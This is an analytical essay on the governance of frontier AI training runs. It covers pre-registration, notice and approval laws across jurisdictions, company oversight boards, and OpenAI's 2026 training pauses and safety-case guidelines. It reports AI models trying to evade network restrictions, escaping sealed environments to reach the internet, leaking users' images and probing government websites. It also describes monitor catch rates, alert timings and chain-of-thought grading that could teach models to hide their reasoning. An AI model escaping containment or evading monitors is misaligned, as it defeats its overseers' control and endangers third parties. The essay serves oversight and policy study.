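A developer can follow its plan and still release a dangerous model, because the plan may contain a poor test. Pre-registering every detail of Anthropic's 24-hour check of Claude Mythos Preview and reporting the results honestly would not have made the check strong enough.

Pre-registration does not show whether a test measures the right thing. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a post on a statistics blog, makes this point about models that predict outcomes from data. It proposes that researchers answer a set of questions before training, partly to help them notice if they drift from what they meant to measure, but this does not guarantee that the measure is a good one. McCaslin and colleagues likewise warn against using the STREAM reporting standard to judge whether a model is safe. A report can fully meet the standard even if its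 tests and conclusions are badly flawed, as long as it gives outsiders enough information to notice the flaws.

This could happen under the invented rule with five conditions. Suppose a model improved novices' performance by 90 percentage points and testers got past its safeguards every time. It would easily meet two of the conditions. If it narrowly missed the other three, the developer could keep the lower risk level and truthfully report that it had followed its registered rule.

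An outsider who read that rule before the tests could have asked for a sixth condition, under which an extreme result on any one measure is enough to raise the risk level. Registered reports let journal reviewers make this kind of request, and a frontier developer could let a review board or an advisory committee do the same. The reviewers would need to know enough about weapons and AI to spot the flaw in the rule, and to spot it before the developer had a score it might want to defend.

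## Laws on reporting planned training runs

A government can hardly review plans for a training run it doesn't know about. As of December 2026, no US law in force requires developers to report planned training runs. The European Union requires developers to give notice once they know a model will cross a compute threshold, and China requires ethics committees to approve some AI research before it starts.

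### What a developer could disclose

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout development, including before training where appropriate. They also promised to publish how they do this, unless publication would increase risk or reveal more commercial information than the benefit to society justifies, and to share the more sensitive details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists eight kinds of information that a company could disclose before a training run.

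| Information | Use to a reviewer | Commercial sensitivity | Public or government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Testers and security agencies can plan their work | High, since rivals could guess release dates | Open question |
| Computation, in FLOP | Shows whether a compute threshold applies | High, since it hints at cost and performance | Open question |
| Training data | Reveals, for example, biological data that could add dangerous abilities | High, and it may also help copyright lawsuits | Open question |
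| Expected abilities and risks | Shows whether the model may approach a risk threshold | High | Open question |
| Monitoring during training | Shows whether the company would notice surprises | Some | Public, minus details that help attackers |
| Location, owner, power source and capacity of the computers | Helps a government spot undeclared runs | Some, since it hints at costs | Public, unless the location adds risk |
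| Security measures | Shows how hard it would be to steal or sabotage the model | Some, but attackers are the main worry | Public assurance, with details for government |
| Who will test the model, with what resources and time | Shows whether the testing is serious | Low, since companies often publish it later | Public |

On the four open questions, Belfield would weigh commercial harm against public benefit. A company could often give the government an exact figure and the public a range. For instance, if it announced a run of between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations, rivals would learn little about its costs.

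The reported items are more useful together because a reviewer can check them against each other. Suppose a company reports a run of 90 days on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and expects to use 40% of that capacity. Multiplying these figures gives about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If the company had declared only 8 × 10²⁵, just below a threshold of 10²⁶, the regulator could ask it to account for the other three quarters.

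Belfield expects reporting to be a small burden because companies already have all of this information. That is probably true of dates, chips and locations, but a forecast of dangerous abilities may take longer because the company's lawyers will want to review it before it goes to a regulator.

The list suits pre-training better than reinforcement learning (RL). No item specifically covers the tasks a model will practise, how a grader will score them or which networks the model can reach. Claude Mythos Preview sometimes tried to get around network restrictions during training, and a regulator with all eight items might still not have known to ask about that. A notice for an RL run should cover those three subjects and name the person who can halt the run.

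### From notice to approval

Belfield's earlier paper, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed increasingly strict requirements, from notice through risk assessment to government approval. For the risk assessment, the developer would submit evidence about the model's expected abilities, its security and the planned tests, and independent assessors could comment.

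Other duties would become stricter at the same time. Companies that now describe their security might have to meet a fixed standard. Owners of large data centres might have to send auditors anonymised records of how customers use the chips, and later allow inspections. Regulators could enforce these duties by denying advanced chips to companies that do not comply, which would probably worry a frontier developer more than a fine.

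*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) makes the more modest proposal that each national government keep a confidential registry of frontier models, much as regulators keep lists of medical devices and chemicals. Developers would record each model's size, computation, training data, security and test results, and update the entry twice a year. Companies that use a frontier model would have to check that it was registered, and developers that broke the rules would be fined a percentage of their turnover.

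The registry would not require a licence, and developers would have until deployment to register. Registration would come too late for prior review, and the registry would miss models that a company only used internally. Governments could fix this by opening an entry when a run is planned, using the developer's estimates at first and adding actual figures later. The registry would then also show how accurate each developer's forecasts are.

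### The laws in late 2026

The main laws and proposals differ in what a developer must file, and hardly any of them let anyone refuse a run.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it asks for before training | Who could refuse the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | Ended in January 2025 | Training plans and security measures | Nobody |
| California SB 1047 | Never became law | A written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down | Nobody in advance |
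| California SB 53 | In force | Nothing about individual runs | Nobody |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | The developer's name, owners and contacts | Nobody |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts on 1 January 2027 | The developer's name, owners and contacts | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | In force | Notice that a model will cross 10²⁵ operations | Nobody, though the Commission can restrict sales later |
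| China's ethics review measures | In force since December 2023 | A research plan, for some projects | An ethics committee |
| US executive order, June 2026 | In force, but voluntary | Nothing | Nobody, under the order itself |

### A federal duty that lasted 15 months

In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to tell the federal government about planned or current training runs using more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report their security measures and the results of tests in which experts tried to make the model misbehave. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry.

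In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed collecting quarterly reports that would include plans for the next six months. Belfield quotes the department as saying it asked about security because hostile actors might disable or manipulate models the government relied on. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

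This reporting requirement was the closest the United States has come to Belfield's bottom rung. It rested on an executive order, so a later president could end it in a day, whereas a statutory duty would have been harder to remove.

### Three state laws without a training notice

California's legislature tried to go further with SB 1047, which it passed in August 2024. The bill covered models that would use more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and make sure it could shut the model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing among other things that small, specialised models could be just as dangerous as those it covered. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the bill's successor, SB 53, left out the safety requirements that applied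 before training.

SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws now in force. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model it plans to train with more than 10²⁶ operations. It does not have to tell the state that it has started training, but it must publish a report when it releases the model and report serious safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. A company with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Such a company must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

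Because companies must follow their frameworks, a company whose framework promises an outside review before each large training run would break the law by skipping one. However, the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Its lawyers might also advise it to promise less, to lower the risk of a violation.

New York and Illinois come closer to requiring permission. From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The amended New York act (New York State Senate, 2026) requires the statement to give the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* requires almost exactly the same information, and neither act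 requires the company to disclose what it plans to train.

The specific penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day in both states, plus the unpaid share. The daily penalty adds up to $365,000 a year, less than 0.4% of the cost of a $100 million training run. Violating some other duties, such as the duty to report incidents, can bring a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

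Both states could ask for more information without passing another law. Each statement must include any information the regulator requires, and New York's regulator may also consider more reporting rules to improve safety and transparency. It could arguably use these powers to request the dates of planned training runs and the amount of computation they would use, though a company might challenge that in court.

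Illinois will require a yearly outside audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that this duty and the duty to publish a framework start only in January 2028. The auditor will check whether the company met the act's requirements, including following its own framework, and will not approve future training runs.

### Early notice in the European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. According to the act's preamble, developers can know before training ends whether a model will reach the threshold, because they allocate computing power in advance. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission asks them to estimate the total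 computation before a large pre-training run begins.

The deadline for the notice depends on when the company knows how much computing the run will use. A company that sets its computing budget two months before the run must give notice well before training starts, but one that sets it on the first day may give notice two weeks into the run. In either case, the company doesn't have to wait for an answer, whereas a US drug company must wait 30 days before it tests a new drug on people.

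The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computation used to train it. Unless the Commission accepts this argument, the developer has further duties on testing, security and incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, published by the Commission in July 2025, sets out how to meet them. Companies that sign it agree to confirm a safety framework within four weeks of the notice and to run lighter tests at set points during development. They must also give the Commission's AI Office a safety report on the model, normally by the time it goes on sale. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

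The act lets the Commission fine developers from 2 August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may also restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it altogether. It can't forbid a training run, but a developer that could lose European customers has a reason to take the Commission's questions seriously during one. The act is much weaker for a model that never goes on sale, because many of its duties depend on a company placing the model on the market.

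### Ethics committees in China

China's written rules provide the strongest form of prior review. Its trial measures on ethics review in science and technology took effect in December 2023 and apply to companies as well as universities and hospitals. An organisation that does AI research in ethically sensitive areas must set up a committee of at least seven people, including some outsiders. The committee examines the research plan before work starts and may approve it, demand changes or reject it, normally within 30 days. It then checks approved projects at least once a year and can suspend or end them.

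For some projects, outside experts must also review the plan after the committee approves it. A government list of these projects includes three kinds of AI work: algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk, and systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health.

A chatbot with millions of users might fall under the first of these. But the list does not mention computation, cyberattacks or models that evade their developers' control, so a company could reasonably doubt whether it covers a particular training run. The rules are not a general licence for frontier training. The initial review is also done by the company's own committee, which has the same independence problems as other internal boards.

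In August 2025, the industry ministry and other departments published draft measures specific to AI. The draft proposed local service centres that could review projects for other organisations, which could help small companies that lack the experts to staff a committee. Separate rules require security assessments for many chatbots before the public can use them, but by then the developer has finished training.

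China's rules show that a government can require companies to submit AI research plans to a committee with the power to reject them, but not how often the committees reject plans or whether any committee has changed a frontier training run.

### Access before release in the United States

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, deals with models that already exist or are nearly finished. It directs the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to develop classified tests of how well a model can attack computers. The NSA's director uses these tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom the government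 helps to select.

All of this is voluntary. The order says that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or advance clearance for developing or releasing a model. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the administration had finished the framework by August and describes it as "secretive".

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter restricting access to its models from abroad and by foreign nationals inside the United States, according to Chris McGuire on ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about technology and China. US law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export, even if both people are in the United States. Anthropic withdrew its Fable and Mythos models from everyone, probably because it could not reliably check every user's nationality.

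About two weeks later, the department let listed trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Claude Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The models became available again on 1 July. Meanwhile, OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, as Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports.

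The government therefore used a power that its own order expressly does not grant. This does not strictly contradict the order, which limits only what that section authorises, because export controls rest on other laws. The legal basis is still doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls the export regulations a "strained fit", partly because it is hard to treat a model's future answers, which do not exist yet, as something the company has exported. The government could have put the models on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created the category for model weights.

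So far officials have used this power on finished models, but it might also apply to training. The exemption for Anthropic's foreign employees suggests that the first letter had covered them, and a developer that had to keep its foreign researchers away from a model could struggle to continue training it.

It compares badly with review by an IRB, which must explain a rejection and let the investigator respond. Anthropic received a private letter. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticizes officials for preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". Developers can't plan for criteria they haven't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether officials are treating rival companies alike.

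Several proposals would put a clearer procedure into federal law. OpenAI's proposal would require a government evaluation before release, but Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the evaluator couldn't block the model and that the company could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release after compulsory outside testing, which he compares to aircraft regulation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Neither plan would require government approval before a training run starts.

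ARI's proposal would come closer, because senior officials could temporarily halt development as well as release in an emergency. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. That requirement is a sensible safeguard against abuse, but it is poorly suited to a run that hasn't started, because the evidence would be mostly forecasts.

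### Computation as a trigger

A law on reporting planned training runs needs a trigger that developers can apply before training. Computation is the obvious choice, since the company must reserve the chips anyway. The NSA's tests of cyber ability may be a better guide to danger, but they can't be run until there is a model to test. California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, taking into account whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify it.

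*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* puts the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is twice the European threshold but only a fifth of the American one.

The state laws count reinforcement learning (RL) and other later training as well as pre-training, which closes one loophole that critics of thresholds point to. A developer that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations in pre-training and 3 × 10²⁵ in RL would cross the 10²⁶ threshold during the RL run. A law that required notice of planned runs should make the developer give notice before pre-training if it already intended to do the RL, and before the RL run if it decided later. The state laws still do not count the computation a finished model uses to reason at greater length about each answer.

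More efficient training is a bigger problem. ARI warns that models trained with less computation may eventually match today's frontier models. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years. A fixed threshold would then miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

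Only the largest training runs reach 10²⁶ operations today, but more models will probably cross that threshold, and ARI expects its plan to cover a growing group of developers. Raising the threshold would keep the regulator's workload down but exempt more capable models. Lowering it would do the opposite.

This trade-off is much worse for approval than for notice. A company loses little by spending an hour on a form for a harmless run, so a government can set a low threshold for notices. It could then use the forecasts in these notices and test results from earlier models to choose the few plans that need a full review. Even a low threshold would miss a dangerous research idea tested on a small model.

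The company's size is a poor second test. The state laws impose their main duties, including the disclosure statements in New York and Illinois, only on developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing would be exempt, even if it trained the largest model in the world. ARI would cover companies that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. That test is better, but a new company might begin its first large run before it had spent that much, so the test should also include planned spending.

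### Evidence of compliance

In January 2024, the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to make developers report to the Commerce Department. It did not publish the reports or a list of the companies that filed them, and the requirement ended a year later. Outsiders therefore have almost no evidence for judging whether the reports were complete or whether officials used them.

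The public will not be able to answer these questions from California's records either. Summaries of the risks from internal use are exempt from the state's public records law. The first yearly report on safety incidents, due from January 2027, will contain only anonymous, combined figures. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

Companies also decide what to remove from the documents they publish. SB 53 lets them remove trade secrets and security details if they describe and justify the removals as far as they safely can. Khan criticises a similar arrangement in OpenAI's federal proposal because the yearly audit would check whether a company followed its own framework, not whether its public report was complete. Khan proposes that companies file a full version with a regulator and that someone settle disputes over redactions.

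The events of June 2026 are better evidence of compliance, but with a different kind of rule. Anthropic and OpenAI both publicly limited their models within days of government pressure. An unreported training run would be much harder to detect. Regulators could look for unexplained activity in large data centres, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a proposal to send a cryptographic puzzle to random chips. A chip that answered late might be busy with an undeclared run, but the auditor would learn only that it was in use, not what it was computing.

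New York and Illinois must publish lists of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. Few companies qualify, so a missing name should be easy to spot in 2027, but the lists will not show what any developer plans to train.

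## Cases of company boards and paused training runs

Almost no law lets a government refuse a training run, so the developer usually decides for itself. Some technology companies have set up boards to advise on or check such decisions, and OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. Each case raises the same questions about who sat on the body, what the company showed it and when, what power it had, and what happened.

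Cases can show how a board fails and what makes a company listen to one, but not how often either happens. A mass resignation makes the news, while a board that quietly improves a plan or approves a bad one leaves no public record. Also, most accounts come from the companies or from people who have fallen out with them.

| Body | Members | When the company consults it | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's external advisory council (2019) | Eight outsiders | Never did | Advice |
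| Axon's AI ethics board (2018 to 2022) | About a dozen outside experts | Before trials of new products, with one large exception | Advice |
| DeepMind's review committee | Employees | Before releases, among other times | Whatever management allows |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (since 2024) | A few directors | Before major releases | Can delay a release |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (since 2023) | Trustees with no financial stake | When choosing directors, and in some high-risk cases | Can choose most of the directors |

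### Three early boards

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. The members included a philosopher, a former diplomat, the head of a drone company and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They were to meet four times that year and advise on matters such as facial recognition. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. One member withdrew, and Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

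The dispute was about who sat on Google's council, so nobody learned whether its advice would have been good. The formation committee that Schuett and colleagues recommend might have noticed the opposition earlier. Google could end the council in a day because no contract or charter protected it.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had more success at first. In 2019 its ethics board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. The advice was easy for the company to follow because it already doubted that the technology was accurate enough.

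Axon then proposed letting a few police departments try drones armed with Tasers. In May 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against the trial. Later that month, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones for use in schools, although board members had pleaded with it not to. The board criticised the plan in public the same day. Axon paused the project on 5 June, and nine board members announced their resignations the next day.

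The board had reviewed the original plan early and voted against it, but within weeks the company announced a more ambitious one. Public criticism then made the company back down, though much of it came from people outside the board, so it is unclear how much credit the members deserve. The members were free to publish their objections, whereas a company would probably ask a board that reviewed frontier training plans to sign a confidentiality agreement. In that case, the board should insist on the right to say publicly that it had objected, even if it couldn't say why.

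DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, relied on a committee of its own staff, which by the company's account met every two weeks to review projects, papers and partnerships. The projects it reviewed included AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. DeepMind also consulted more than 30 outside experts, in fields such as biology and biosecurity, about the benefits and risks of releasing AlphaFold. In July 2021 it published the code and a free database of predicted structures, and biologists soon used both widely.

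The release went well, but the committee may not deserve much credit, since DeepMind might have released AlphaFold the same way without it. The committee was also deciding how to share a system that had been working since 2020, which is much easier than deciding whether to build one. DeepMind still relies on internal bodies. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes the company's policy that groups such as its AGI Safety Council will review and approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold.

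### Oversight at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's directors created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Its first members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, whose decisions it was supposed to oversee. Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Management briefs the committee on safety tests before a major release, and the committee can delay the release until the company has dealt with its concerns.

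Employees do most of the work before a case reaches the board committee. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. Management can accept or reject the recommendation, and the committee oversees the decision. OpenAI did not name the group's members when it published the framework, so outsiders couldn't check whether any of them also ran the projects under review.

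The committee has more legal support than most company boards. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments about how it would make safety decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors those commitments, calls this "the narrow domain in which total nonprofit control survived the restructuring". But the committee works in private, and Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in 2025 whether it had ever stopped a release or required changes to one.

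Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more control over who sits on the company's board than over individual projects. Its trustees choose some of the directors, and the company's rules let them choose a majority. In 2025, they appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Some high-risk cases also go to the directors and the trust, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*. The trustees could eventually replace directors who ignored a danger, but a training run might be over by then. Anthropic has said that a large enough majority of its shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. There is no public case of the trust delaying a model.

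Neither body routinely decides on individual training runs. Instead, the companies have written down conditions under which they would stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three such policies and found that all of them set conditions for halting development. The policies only expressed an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties. In August 2026, OpenAI became the first company to show how it responds when it thinks it may have met one of its own conditions.

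### The Hugging Face incident and the August pause

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that the models behind the Hugging Face incident had escaped from a sealed environment during testing (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's employees made the important decisions, including how to test a model of unknown ability, whether to supervise it, and how soon to resume work afterwards.

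OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and frontier RL runs, which it considered the riskiest work, so other tests in which a model used tools could go unmonitored. A reviewer of the test plan could have asked which work had no monitoring.

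After the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then restored a restricted way to execute code and considered the other work case by case.

A separate problem followed in August. OpenAI's framework calls a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. If a model reaches this level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

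On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might be Critical. In a statement on the website of Rep. Lieu's office, it said it "cannot rule out" that level. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and it told the White House, though no law required it to.

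OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes what the company had paused.

| Work | Status on 18 August |
|---|---|
| RL training of the latest models meant for release | Paused for two weeks |
| The largest planned frontier RL run | On hold during smaller runs and tests |
| Many tasks involving Astra | Paused until they met new security rules |
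| Other Astra training and tests | Continuing under those rules |

Of these, the hold on the largest run comes closest to prior review, because the company had to collect more evidence before going ahead. The two-week pause was shorter than the time China's ethics committees or US pathogen reviewers normally get.

Under the new rules, detectors inspected the model's internal activity at every word fragment it produced and passed anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that this added about 20% to the cost of running the monitored models. The system was meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the work if they couldn't. A model could therefore continue working for up to an hour after the system first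 detected a problem.

### Whether the written rule worked

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of development over safety. The company had promised to pause in such cases years before Astra existed, and the promise presumably made it harder to keep going. This is some evidence that a rule can influence a company even when nobody outside can enforce it.

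But the rule left much open to interpretation. Some Astra training continued, although "halt further development" sounds like a complete stop. OpenAI could reply that it had not established that Astra was Critical, or that it had already specified adequate safeguards for the work that continued. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that the condition for resuming is circular. OpenAI may continue once it has specified safeguards that meet its Critical standard, but it also writes that standard and had not published one. Even if the Safety and Security Committee followed its procedure perfectly, the public would not know what it had required.

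*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched the model as GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. Five weeks may have been enough to make Astra safe to release, but outsiders had no published standard to check it against.

In August OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an entry in an OECD database of AI incidents. The company also announced that it would rewrite the framework. It had good reasons to, since the framework had paid too little attention to risks during training. But a rule binds a company only loosely if the company can rewrite it soon after first applying it.

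Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, gave OpenAI credit for the pause but did not take it as proof that the system worked. He argued that a company has to be willing to pause when it would lose little by doing so before it will pause when it would lose a lot. A company whose models have just broken into somebody else's computers has selfish reasons to improve its security, so the August pause is weak evidence about what OpenAI would do if only strangers were at risk.

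Axios reported that Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. But Anthropic had already undone part of Claude Mythos's training because of an alignment mistake, according to the company's risk report, which Mowshowitz cites. Developers may well interrupt training more often than the public hears, including for ordinary technical reasons, so the number of announced pauses would not show which company is most careful.

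### The second pause

OpenAI began a second pause on 20 September, according to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report by The Verge. The pause covered training, testing and tool use for OpenAI's most capable models, and came after a model in a sealed environment had reached the internet. OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had leaked users' images and probed government websites.

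The evidence for the exact date of the pause is thin, but the pause itself is better supported. *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家, also reports it, and OpenAI later described it as a decision that had weakened its position against competitors.

This pause came about a month after OpenAI announced stricter isolation for its training machines. The August measures either had not reached the environment in question or were not strong enough. The company had checked its own work and resumed too early. An outside reviewer might have caught this mistake by trying to break out of the environment before training resumed.

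OpenAI did something similar before it resumed frontier training in environments with no internet connection. According to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, the company had used its strongest models to attack the barriers, and they found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. By November, the system stopped a task automatically if monitors detected that a model had reached the internet, and staff could halt a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). That is much faster than an hour, at least for escapes that the monitors detect.

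### A safety case for a training run

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI published guidelines for deciding when training should go ahead. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that "structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The company hopes this documentation will eventually amount to a full safety case, but concedes that it can't yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because each new level of ability brings behaviour nobody designed.

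*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about deploying a system in a given context. A safety case for training is harder to make because the finished model does not exist when the run begins, whereas engineers can inspect an aircraft before it carries passengers. The argument therefore has to rely partly on the machines, tasks and staff that are already in place.

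*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, summarises what training teams should cover under OpenAI's guidelines. The first subject is alignment training, where people and software should check the training data, adjust the graders, and repair tasks on which a model could score well by cheating. The team should also watch for signs that the model recognises a test and changes its behaviour.

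Next, to contain the model, the team should secure both the sealed environment and the computers that host it, keep attacking them to find weaknesses, and store tamper-proof records of everything the model does. Finally, the monitors should catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour, even if this causes some false alarms. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert by its deadline, the run should pause automatically.

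The example below shows what part of a safety case might look like for the company described earlier, which plans an RL run to make a model better at finding software flaws. The figures are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Open doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't reach the internet during the run | The machines have no outside connection, and the previous model failed to break out in two weeks of trying | The new model may be better at breaking out |
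| The run won't reward cheating | Staff and software checked 4,000 tasks and repaired 130 | A stronger model may find loopholes that the checkers missed |
| Staff can stop an attack in time | Monitors caught 190 of 200 staged attacks, and staff stopped the run within 35 seconds each time | Real attacks may be harder to spot |

A reviewer can turn each of these doubts into a condition. For the first, the company could repeat the escape test on a snapshot of the new model taken a third of the way through the run. The third claim has a problem even if real attacks are no subtler than staged ones. The monitors caught 95% of the staged attacks, so they would miss an average of one in every 20 real attempts. The reviewer might ask for a second, independent monitor, or conclude that the barriers must be strong enough to contain the attacks the monitors miss.

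OpenAI's guidelines also require a dissent report from someone who did not write the safety case. The report must identify any flaws in the case and give a separate view of the risk, and the training team must respond to it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.

The leaders of a training run are answerable for its safety case, and their performance reviews should take the safety case into account. The company should pause all affected runs if it discovers something that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw. According to IT之家, the company should also be able to trace where it has used a misaligned model, for instance to generate data or grade another model. Otherwise a fault could spread to later models before anyone found it.

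These are good rules for an internal review. The dissent report is probably the best of them, since a part-time board is unlikely to find every flaw in a long technical document on its own. But OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into effect when it published them, and a public example of a dissent report changing a training run would be much better evidence than the rules themselves.

### Who outside the company judges it

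OpenAI's guidelines would make safety cases available to internal oversight bodies, such as the Safety and Security Committee, and give auditors enough access to check them. But only OpenAI's executives would have the right to stop a training run, even if an auditor concluded that the safety case was weak.

The law may not add much. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. The framework applies to models that OpenAI has released, and to internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. California's requirement that a company follow its published framework probably wouldn't cover a promise that appears only in the September guidelines.

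*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments support independent organisations able to review safety cases, and consider using them to judge whether companies comply with future rules. OpenAI has called for something similar. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, acknowledged that "frontier laboratories largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks". In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), he asks for independent verification and shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

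Outsiders have reviewed some evidence about training, but after the event. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded some models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. Such grading could teach a model to make its reasoning look harmless instead of behaving better. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, examined OpenAI's analysis of the damage in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* and mostly agreed with it. Redwood offered to do more reviews of this kind.

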